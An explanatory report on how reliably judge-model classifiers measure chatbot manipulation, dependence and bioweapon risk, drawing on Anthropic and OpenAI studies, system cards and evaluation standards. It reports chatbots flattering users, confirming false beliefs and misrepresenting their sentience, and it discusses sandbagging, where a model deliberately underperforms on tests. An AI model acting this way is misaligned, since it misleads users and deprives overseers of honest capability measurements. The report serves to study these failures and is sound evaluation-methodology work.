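Developers can also look for manipulation and dependence in real chatbot conversations using classifiers, which are automated evaluators that sort conversations into categories. This method covers far more people than any trial, so it can detect harms that occur in only one conversation in a thousand. But in the largest studies, nobody read the conversations behind the published rates. When harms are this rare, most flags could be false alarms even if the classifier wrongly flags only a tiny share of harmless conversations.

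### What the classifiers found

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. The study has three main categories:

- *Reality distortion*: the chatbot confirms a false or doubtful belief, for example that the government is following the user.
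- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the chatbot settle moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the chatbot wrote.

A small judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe in every category. It also rated four warning signs: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the chatbot and treating it as an authority.

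Opus 4.5 rated the potential for reality distortion as severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe ratings in the other two categories were rarer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

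Claude rarely invented false information in the conversations flagged for reality distortion. More often it agreed too emphatically with something the user already believed, and users usually asked for that agreement. Such agreement can do harm without steering anyone towards a goal, so the rate of disempowerment potential doesn't measure how often manipulation occurs.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise). The company selected roughly 38,000 conversations, out of 1 million, in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge model, found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

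OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates per user and per message:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Averages like these can hide a small group of heavily affected people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, covered more than 3 million conversations. It used 25 classifiers to detect emotional cues such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations.

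### How many of the severe flags are correct?

The 0.076 per cent of conversations that Opus 4.5 rated severe for reality distortion comes to about 1,140. Even if every one of those ratings were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only 0.076 per cent. That sounds excellent, but small differences below that ceiling change the result completely:

| False-positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are correct |
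|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,140 | 100% |
| 0.025% | 375 | 765 | 67% |
| 0.05% | 750 | 390 | 34% |
| 0.07% | 1,050 | 90 | 8% |

The published validation covered only 50 conversations, too few to show which row is closest to the truth. Even if the classifier had made no errors on 50 harmless conversations, by the rule of three its false-positive rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, or about 90,000 false flags. To show that no more than a tenth of the flags were false, someone would have to check about 39,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags.

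Reading a random 100 of the 1,140 flagged conversations would have been far easier, but the study's privacy rules didn't allow anyone to read them. If 80 of the 100 had deserved the rating, the true share among all 1,140 would probably have been between 71 and 87 per cent.

Many of the conversations wrongly rated severe may be milder cases rather than harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues clustered 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. If those were all they found, about 6,060 were rated moderate. If Opus 4.5 had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong. Those conversations would still be worrying, but the reported rate of severe cases would be too high.

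The same uncertainty affects projections. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. If the classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent, the figure would be about 26,000, before adding any it missed. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

False alarms can distort per-user rates even more than per-message rates. Suppose a classifier for psychosis wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week. The false flags would equal only a tenth of OpenAI's estimated rate for messages. But if one flagged message is enough to count a user, the classifier would wrongly count about 0.05 per cent of users, most of OpenAI's 0.07 per cent estimate. The company acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but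 its report gives no false-positive rate.

### Checking conversations that nobody may read

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that uses language models to classify and summarise conversations without showing them to a person. The researchers saw rates and summaries of clusters, and noticed during development that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

To validate the classifier, the researchers used conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. One person rated 50 of these, all in English, on the three main categories and the four warning signs, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. Being within one level isn't very demanding on a four-level scale, since it counts a moderate conversation rated severe as a success.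 Because there was only one human rater, the study can't show how often two people would agree.

The Haiku 4.5 screen kept about 22 per cent of the shared conversations for closer rating, compared with 7 per cent of the main sample, so error rates measured on the shared conversations may not apply to the rest. The researchers also tested the screen and found that it discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe. That test used one Claude model to check another on conversations with Claude, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that both models make.

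Anthropic's study of personal guidance had a similar limit. Staff checked a small number of the judge model's verdicts, again only on conversations that users had shared.

Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples. They also compared the classifiers' results with a survey, which let them check the results without reading anyone's messages. Among about 400 users, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is decent evidence that the classifiers detect real differences between groups of users, but it can't show whether any particular flag is correct. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones.

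Researchers can read conversations if users donate them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories from 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Three to five of the researchers labelled each history for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance. Their agreement was good, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, though they had written the definitions and practised applying them together.

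At least one sign of reliance appeared in 63 per cent of the histories, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5 per cent. The most frequent sign of reliance was sharing details of one's private life, which is little cause for concern on its own. A developer who counted every sign of reliance as harm would overstate the frequency of harm sixfold.

Open models met the researchers' standard for detecting 12 of the 14 behaviours. But the researchers chose the best of many combinations of model and prompt using the same data they reported results on, which tends to overstate performance. The test sets also contained one positive example for every four negative ones, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that precision would differ at the rates at which the behaviours naturally occur.

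The difference could be very large. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of the positive examples in such a test, and 90 per cent of its flags are correct. It must then flag 2.5 per cent of the negatives. In 16 of 12,726 messages, users claimed that only the chatbot could meet their needs. If the detector's error rates stayed the same on these messages, it would produce about 14 true flags and 318 false ones. The number of false flags might be lower in practice, because half of the negatives in the test were deliberately difficult.

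The detectors missed every example of the two rarest behaviours, which were a user seeing no need to talk to other people (five messages) and compulsively returning to the chatbot (one example). Both are among the plainest signs of the isolation and dependence that a developer would want to find.

Other donated collections come from people known to have had problems. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer models using transcripts from 18 users who reported "delusional spirals", in which long conversations with a chatbot reinforced false beliefs. It found that the newer models still showed behaviours typical of such spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that the chatbot had misrepresented its sentience or abilities to every participant. But everyone in that sample had reported harm, so it can't show how many people hear the same claims and are unaffected.

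*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) has a broader sample of 766 people. The researchers linked these people's chat histories to a depression questionnaire, which provided a measure of health from outside the chats. The labels for loneliness, sycophancy and similar features came from GPT-4o mini, the judge model whose scores in FUSE were far above the experts', and the paper describes these labels as exploratory and not validated.

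### When clinicians disagree

Even if researchers could read every conversation, they might not agree on how to judge it. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental distress or showing emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The reviewers agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

That figure doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Kappa, which does, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician called half of the responses undesirable, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if each called only a fifth undesirable. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair". The clinicians were judging ChatGPT's responses, so their agreement doesn't measure how well the company's classifiers identify users in distress.

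The size of the improvement that OpenAI reports for an update to GPT-5 depends on who or what did the scoring. The next table gives the reduction in undesirable responses, with the last column calculated from the compliance rates in OpenAI's report:

| | Clinicians | Estimate from real use | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 65% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 65% | 61% |
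| Emotional reliance | 42% | 80% | 94% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every row. The comparison is rough because they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other columns show improvement over an earlier version of GPT-5. The conversations also differed. Still, OpenAI trained the model to follow the same detailed guidelines that its automated tests use for scoring, and a model can get better at meeting those guidelines without improving as much in clinicians' judgment.

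### Trends and their causes

Classifiers can follow changes over months, which is hard to do in a trial. Phang and colleagues tracked heavy users for three months and fitted a trend line to each person's emotional cues. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed more cues over time. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives had caused the increase.

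The trend also included only people who had used the chatbot on at least 14 days, about half of the group. Anyone who stopped sooner, whether after a bad week or because they felt better, would be missing. A falling average could therefore mean that people recovered or that the most troubled ones left.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. If models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the sample. The classifier's error rate might also have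 changed with the style of the newer models.

A simple comparison of voice and text conversations can be misleading. In a sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of Phang and colleagues' classifiers triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text, probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people more emotional, and the chatbot produced more emotional cues in text.

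### What happens outside the conversation

Most of these classifiers read one conversation at a time, which seriously limits their ability to detect long-horizon manipulation. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifier that a problem appearing less than once in 20 messages generally isn't a pattern, unless the conversation is very long or the stakes are very high. The classifier would therefore probably miss the forty remarks about an absent sister if each came in a separate conversation. The remarks are true, so they wouldn't count as reality distortion even if the classifier read them together.

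A company can in principle link one user's conversations, as Phang and colleagues did with account identifiers, but it can't see what the same person discusses with another company's chatbot. OpenAI calls recognising risks that become clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge", and its recent work on this covers self-harm and harm to others, but not manipulation.

Donated histories are often too short to help. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, 63 people donated histories with usable dates, and half of those histories spanned less than about two and a half hours.

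The most important information missing from these conversations is what the person did next and what they would have done without the chatbot. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22 per cent of people mentioned they had also sought help elsewhere, but the company couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked.

### Do users' ratings show whether they were harmed?

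User ratings are a poor check on a classifier's labels, even though users know more about their own lives than the classifier does. Sharma and colleagues found that, in all three categories, users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average.

There are several possible reasons. People enjoy being agreed with, and a user has no reason to doubt a chatbot that has just confirmed their suspicions. People also tend to rate a conversation before they find out how well its advice works. Some may want another person, or a chatbot, to decide for them. The classifier will also sometimes be wrong. For example, a user who struggles with writing may be delighted, perhaps rightly, with a letter that the classifier treats as a decision handed over to a machine.

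Ratings were much lower when the conversation contained signs that the user had come to regret an action. As evidence that users can recognise harm once it has happened, this result is partly circular, because the classifier finds such cases by looking for statements like "I regretted it instantly", and people who write that are unlikely to click thumbs up. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still got above-average ratings. In one group, most users who had acted on such beliefs, some by ending relationships, went on believing them.

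Regret is a poor substitute for ground truth. People who remain deceived don't feel it, and those who come to regret a conversation may never return to it to say so. Someone can also regret a sensible message because the recipient took it badly.

The classifiers found signs of users acting on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound because much regret goes unrecorded. That is reasonable only if the classifiers wrongly flagged few conversations, and the researchers had tested them on only a handful of confirmed examples.

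Users' objections are hard to interpret too. Under the instructions for rating reality distortion, pushback lowers the severity rating because it suggests that users are keeping their own judgement. But users can also push back to get agreement, arguing until Claude abandons a balanced answer. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18 per cent of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9 per cent of those where the user didn't.

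## What developers report about their evaluators and what standards require

Outsiders can judge a developer's evaluator only by what the developer discloses. Most leading AI companies publish a report with each new model, called a system card or model card, that describes their safety tests and conclusions. If a system card doesn't mention checking the evaluator against experts, the company may have skipped the check or may have done it without reporting it.

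*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for these reports, has 28 criteria for what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It isn't designed for trials with people or for red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model.

### What STREAM requires about automated grading

Three of the criteria apply when a model grades the answers. A report earns half a point for the minimum and a full point for the rest.

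| | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Which model graded | The model's name | Whether the company modified it for grading, and how |
| By what process | A brief description of the rubric, the instructions and how the grader judged answers | A sample prompt, which the company may redact, and how it combined repeated grades |
| Compared with whom | Whether the company checked the grader against experts, another automated grader or nobody, and who the experts were | A measure of agreement, and whether the check covered all the answers or only some |

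A few sentences would satisfy most of these requirements. A company can earn full credit on the last one without validating its grader, as long as it discloses this and briefly explains why. A comparison with another automated grader also counts, although two judge models may make the same mistakes.

STREAM includes sample text for each criterion. In the sample text for validation, three microbiologists regrade a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and their scores have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated grader's. That figure is useful, but it wouldn't justify using the scores for a threshold decision. In FUSE, the judge model's defence scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts' scores but were 24 points too high. A company whose evaluator had the same fault could truthfully report a correlation like the one in the sample text, and readers couldn't detect the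 fault unless the company also reported the offset.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) had helped write the standard. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of them scored each criterion separately, then all three researchers settled any disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment.

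| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The long-form questions matter most here because long answers leave the most to the grader's judgement. STREAM cites the o3 report as an example of relying on automated grading for chemical and biological tests, yet for the long-form questions the report did not meet the minimum on 14 of the 22 applicable criteria.

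The counts probably understate how open the companies were, because only information in the company's report qualifies for credit under the standard. If a benchmark's original paper reports how well human experts did, the company gets no credit unless it repeats the figure in its own report.

Leaving the figure out makes a report harder to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test than the model did.

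No report stated what results would have led the company to a different view of the risk. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not a rule for combining the results. Without such a rule fixed in advance, a company can always find a reason why a high score on one test doesn't matter.

The three reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already becoming more detailed. OpenAI's 2026 reporting is more detailed in at least one respect, because it gives a numerical threshold for a biology test.

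### Good reporting of a weak test

STREAM covers only whether outsiders have enough information to find an evaluation's faults, so a company can meet every criterion and still have run a bad evaluation.

In the o3 report, for example, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of virology troubleshooting that required them to pick one correct answer from a list. This suggested that the new model was no better. SecureBio, the research organisation that developed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, which requires them to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

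Reed and colleagues suggest both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. Software can mark either version against an answer key, so a bad judge model can't explain the tie. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method. The problem was mainly the test, though a sentence on the easier format's likely effect would have helped readers.

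On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) discloses another questionable design, which readers could not otherwise have criticised. In one cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5.1 has to break into a system through a particular weakness. If the attack succeeds, a judge model decides whether it used that weakness, and the judge is always the same model as the one being tested. Judge models tend to favour their own family, so a stricter test would use a different judge or have people check some of the verdicts.

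Readers can't tell whether a test is good if it is poorly reported. The Claude Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning. The answer would greatly affect what a high score meant.

Better reporting also can't fix a shortage of good tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examined the practices of eight AI companies. It found that the most common tests were public benchmarks, that models quickly reached top scores on them, and that it was uncertain what the results implied about real risk.

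### A scoring rule on either side of a threshold

OpenAI's reports on its latest models show how much a scoring rule can matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests that range from open-ended questions about laboratory protocols to predictions of how proteins will function.

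According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights (the numbers that training sets) as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. The two models' results on a test of knowledge about biological risk were:

| | GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 9.4% | 29.2% |
| Score, with refusals counted as wrong | 78.3% | 63.3% |

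Refusals appear to account for the whole gap between the two models' scores, as one would expect from models with the same weights. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives about 86 and 89 per cent. The calculation is rough, because OpenAI based the scores on the most common of 32 answers and may have measured refusals differently. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that GPT-Rosalind-6 knew much more.

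OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, because safety training may hide what a model knows. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0 per cent on this measure. OpenAI treats 80 per cent as an indication of "High" capability, the level below "Critical" in its safety framework, so the model exceeded that mark only when refusals were counted as correct.

Counting refusals as correct is a cautious choice when testing what a model knows, although a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. FUSE also gave refusals high scores, but its high scores meant that the model was safe. Readers need to know how each test scores refusals to interpret its results.

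After this adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the "High" thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it in that category. The scores were therefore important to the decision, though OpenAI cautions that the tests cover specific abilities and don't fully examine the model's capacity to cause biological harm. The unadjusted score was 1.7 points below the threshold. On a test with free-text answers, a lenient judge model could easily raise a score by that much.

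### Where experts make the decision

Anthropic relies more on experts for its most serious decisions. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

Claude Mythos 5.1 did modestly better than earlier models on automated tests. Expert red-teamers still found weak ideas and poor strategic judgement, and Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2. It concluded the same about Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The experts found that Opus 5.5 made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject didn't notice. A judge model without that expertise would probably miss them too.

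Anthropic used only automated tests in this field for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October. It treated the model as having reached CB-1, and ruled out CB-2 because Haiku 5.5 was less capable than models that experts had already cleared. This is a reasonable use of automated scores, because it depends mainly on ranking the models correctly. But any mistake the experts made about the larger models would carry over to the smaller one.

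The ranking wasn't completely consistent either. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic doesn't say in its summary which of the automated tests, if any, used a judge model.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that slow expert assessments may become impractical as models improve, and urges Anthropic to develop new automated tests for CB-2. The reviewers knew of no such tests that Anthropic had introduced since May 2026. They also question an existing test that gave people up to three hours and the model one million tokens (units of text), worth about $50. They estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If more tokens would have improved the model's answers, its score understates its ability, even if the evaluator graded those answers accurately.

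Changing the threshold can also change the verdict even if every score stays the same. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give these people significant uplift but concludes that the models don't meet the new definition. An evaluator validated against the old threshold would need to be validated again, because experts might agree that a plan offers significant help but disagree about whether it replaces a specialist.

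### Judge models that check the tests

Anthropic also uses judge models to look for problems in its own evaluations, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of how it checked for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for refusals, deliberate mistakes and anything else that seemed worrying, and a researcher followed up the ones it flagged.

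This saves a lot of reading, but it can't reveal sandbagging that Sonnet 4.5 missed. A deliberate mistake in a biology answer may look exactly like an honest one. To estimate how much sandbagging the judge missed, the researcher would also have to read some of the transcripts it passed.

Some newer tests don't need a judge because they use the results of real experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one from OpenAI in which a model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics have already run the experiments but haven't published the results, so the model can't have learned the answers in training.

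The test has only 21 experimental results. If the outcomes are independent, a model that predicts 15 correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50 to 86 per cent. In a related test, models invent new methods for computational biology. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy against held-out data but has to grade its novelty separately, and the experts in FUSE agreed least about novelty. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

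### Tests related to manipulation

Anthropic's summaries of its newest models include threshold decisions about weapons and about AI that can do research on its own, but none about manipulation. The closest test they describe is one for misleading behaviour. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and another AI model reviewed them for eight kinds of behaviour, including lying and flattery. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on seven of the eight.

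The judge scores every session for every behaviour, even when the behaviour is unlikely to come up. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models. The scores can't show how often Claude misleads real users. The summary, which condenses a longer system card, doesn't report how often people agreed with the judge.

Another test covers longer conversations about elections. An AI model plays a user who tries over several messages to get Claude to break Anthropic's rules, for example by helping to mislead voters. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 98 to 99 per cent of conversations, depending on the setting. The test measures whether Claude will help a user manipulate other people, so a chatbot could pass it while slowly manipulating the user.

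### Why companies withhold details

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A rubric for a dangerous task can help an attacker, and a published question may end up in a future model's training data. STREAM quotes Anthropic's promise to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". Reed and colleagues suggest, though the companies did not tell them so, that companies may also protect the methods they use to get the best performance from a model, because those methods could help attackers or have commercial value. Time pressure probably also contributes to omissions, since companies often prepare these reports quickly before a release.

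These reasons apply much better to questions and rubrics than to basic facts about the grader. It's hard to see how an attacker could use the fact that three biologists regraded 200 answers and scored them 6 points lower than the judge model did. For sensitive questions, companies can publish one example with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024.

For anything more sensitive, STREAM accepts *third-party attestation*, a statement from an independent body that has seen the details. The report then gets the same credit as if the company had published the details. The statement's value depends on what that body saw and checked.

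### What outside assessors check

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what outside testing can achieve. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. One early version, tested with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests that earlier models had tended to refuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

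This was a test of the model and its safeguards. To attest to OpenAI's evaluator, SecureBio would need to see OpenAI's rubrics, the judge model's verdicts and a sample of expert grades. Outside testing can show that a company's conclusion about a model is wrong even if nobody has inspected the company's graders, but it can't show whether those graders will be reliable for the next model.

SecureBio has published principles meant to keep its assessments independent and transparent, building on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders early access to study other risks. The reviewers considered this highly concerning because the risk determination depended so much on subjective evidence.

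Outside testers can also find or introduce errors in published figures. On 30 October, OpenAI lowered a biology score for GPT-6 Astra, measured by SecureBio, from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent. Infobae reports that the model could search the web during the test, while the comparison models could not.

Results can also go out of date after publication. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks model responses to 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Most models' scores barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts to about 57 per cent. A system card describes a model only at launch, so it wouldn't show a change like this.

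### What official guidance requires

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guidance on automated evaluation in July 2026. It advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important differences in procedure between automated and human grading. It also recommends that they:

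- check the grader for bias
- keep a record of the judge model's verdicts as well as the target model's answers
- adjust prompts and other settings on different data from the data used for the final results
- consider several judges, or methods such as prediction-powered inference

The advice on separate data applies to graders as well as target models. If a developer rewrites a rubric until the judge model agrees with the experts on 50 answers, agreement on those 50 will be higher than on new ones.

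Following the main recommendation could reveal very little about rare harms. If 2 per cent of outputs are harmful, experts labelling a representative sample of 200 would expect to find four harmful ones. Even if the judge model caught all four, its true miss rate could be as high as 53 per cent. The guidance also refers to "human judgements" without requiring that experts make them.

Many of the evaluations that matter most for weapons and manipulation are outside its scope:

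| Question about a model | Type of evaluation |
|---|---|
| Can a beginner do more with it than with a web search? | Human uplift study |
| Can it do specialised work to a professional standard? | Expert capability assessment |
| How likely is it to manipulate people? | Propensity evaluation |
| Can it complete a long task with software tools? | Agentic evaluation |
| Can a determined user get past its safeguards? | Safeguard testing |

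The Network notes that much of its advice also applies to agentic evaluations, directs readers to RAND for uplift studies, and may cover some of the omitted areas later. But the guidance also doesn't explain how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, so a developer couldn't use it to decide whether a score of 78 per cent on a weapons test is too high.

The Network took three test-design principles from NIST AI 800-2, a best-practice document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the Network cites as an initial public draft. Results should be comparable between models, the test should resemble real use as far as is practical, and the cost should be manageable. These principles can conflict in high-context domains. For example, multiple-choice tests are cheap and their results are easy to compare, but they don't resemble a beginner asking for help over several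 weeks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Network's summary, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the test was supposed to vary or measure, not a flaw in how someone ran it. The filter in FUSE would threaten internal validity because it could discard a dangerous answer for opening with a refusal.

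External validity is the hardest of the three to demonstrate for weapons assistance, because the laboratory trials so far are too few and too small to show whether scores for written plans predict what people can do. To demonstrate it for long-horizon manipulation, the developer would need to know what happened to users months later.

Reproducibility conflicts more directly with secrecy, because other researchers can't repeat a test without its questions, rubric and judge model. An independent body with access to all of them could repeat it and report whether the scores matched. Matching scores would show only that the procedure was stable, not that the scores were accurate, since a judge model can be 20 points too lenient every time.

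## What an external validation would have to include

An external validation tests an automated evaluator against evidence that its developer doesn't control. A full programme would have seven steps, each guarding against a different failure. The sample sizes and pass marks in the worked examples are illustrative because there is no agreed standard for them.

### 1. Fix the claim and the pass mark

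A developer who chooses the measure of success after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the evaluator look good. To prevent this, the developer and the validator would write down in advance what the evaluator is for and what result would count as a failure, a practice known in many fields as preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a strict form of it, in which the people evaluating a model approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start work with the model.

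| Use | What must be right | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The order | The offset varies between model families by less than the smallest score gap that anyone will interpret |
| Screening outputs | Few misses | Sensitivity is at least 90%, even at the bottom of its 95% interval, and the evaluator flags no more than 10% of outputs |
| Threshold decision | The score itself | The whole interval for the corrected score is on one side of the threshold |

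The validator would give a separate verdict for each use. The claim also has to name what the score measures, so that nobody can validate a usability score and then report it as uplift.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) shows how to handle a better measure discovered late. On a test of RNA sequence design, Anthropic found new measures that separated recent models more clearly than the original measures did. It reported both but applied its thresholds only to the original measures, so the new ones couldn't affect the verdict.

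### 2. Sample rare harms without distorting their rate

At a base rate of 2 per cent, experts would have to read about 15,000 random outputs to find 300 harmful ones. They can read far fewer if they enrich the sample by choosing more outputs from places where harm is likely and then correcting for that choice.

Suppose a target model has produced 100,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are harmful. A deliberately broad filter picks out every technical answer on a sensitive subject. The experts then read a random sample from each group:

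| | Picked by the filter | All the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Truly harmful | 1,900 | 100 |
| Outputs the experts read | 1,600 | 400 |
| Harmful outputs they would expect to find | 304 | 0.4 |
| Outputs that each reading represents | 6.25 | 225 |

The experts find their 300 harmful outputs in 2,000 readings. But about 15 per cent of the sample is harmful, a much higher share than in the full set, so the raw results would make the evaluator look more reliable than it is. With a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent in both groups, about three-quarters of its flags would be correct in the sample, compared with about a quarter in the full set. To correct for this, the validator has to weight each result by the number of outputs it represents.

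With this reweighting, the estimated sensitivity also depends heavily on whether the experts find any harmful outputs that the filter didn't pick. If the evaluator catches 258 of the 304 harmful outputs that the filter picked, its estimated sensitivity is 85 per cent. If the experts then find one harmful output among the rest that the evaluator missed, it counts as 225 and the estimate drops to 76 per cent. They have only about a one in three chance of finding any. Even if they find none, there could be up to 675 harmful outputs there by the rule of three, which would be about a quarter of the total. This sample measures sensitivity well only for the filtered group, so the validator should report that figure separately from overall sensitivity.

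The filter must not simply reuse the evaluator's own verdicts, or the sample would contain none of its misses.

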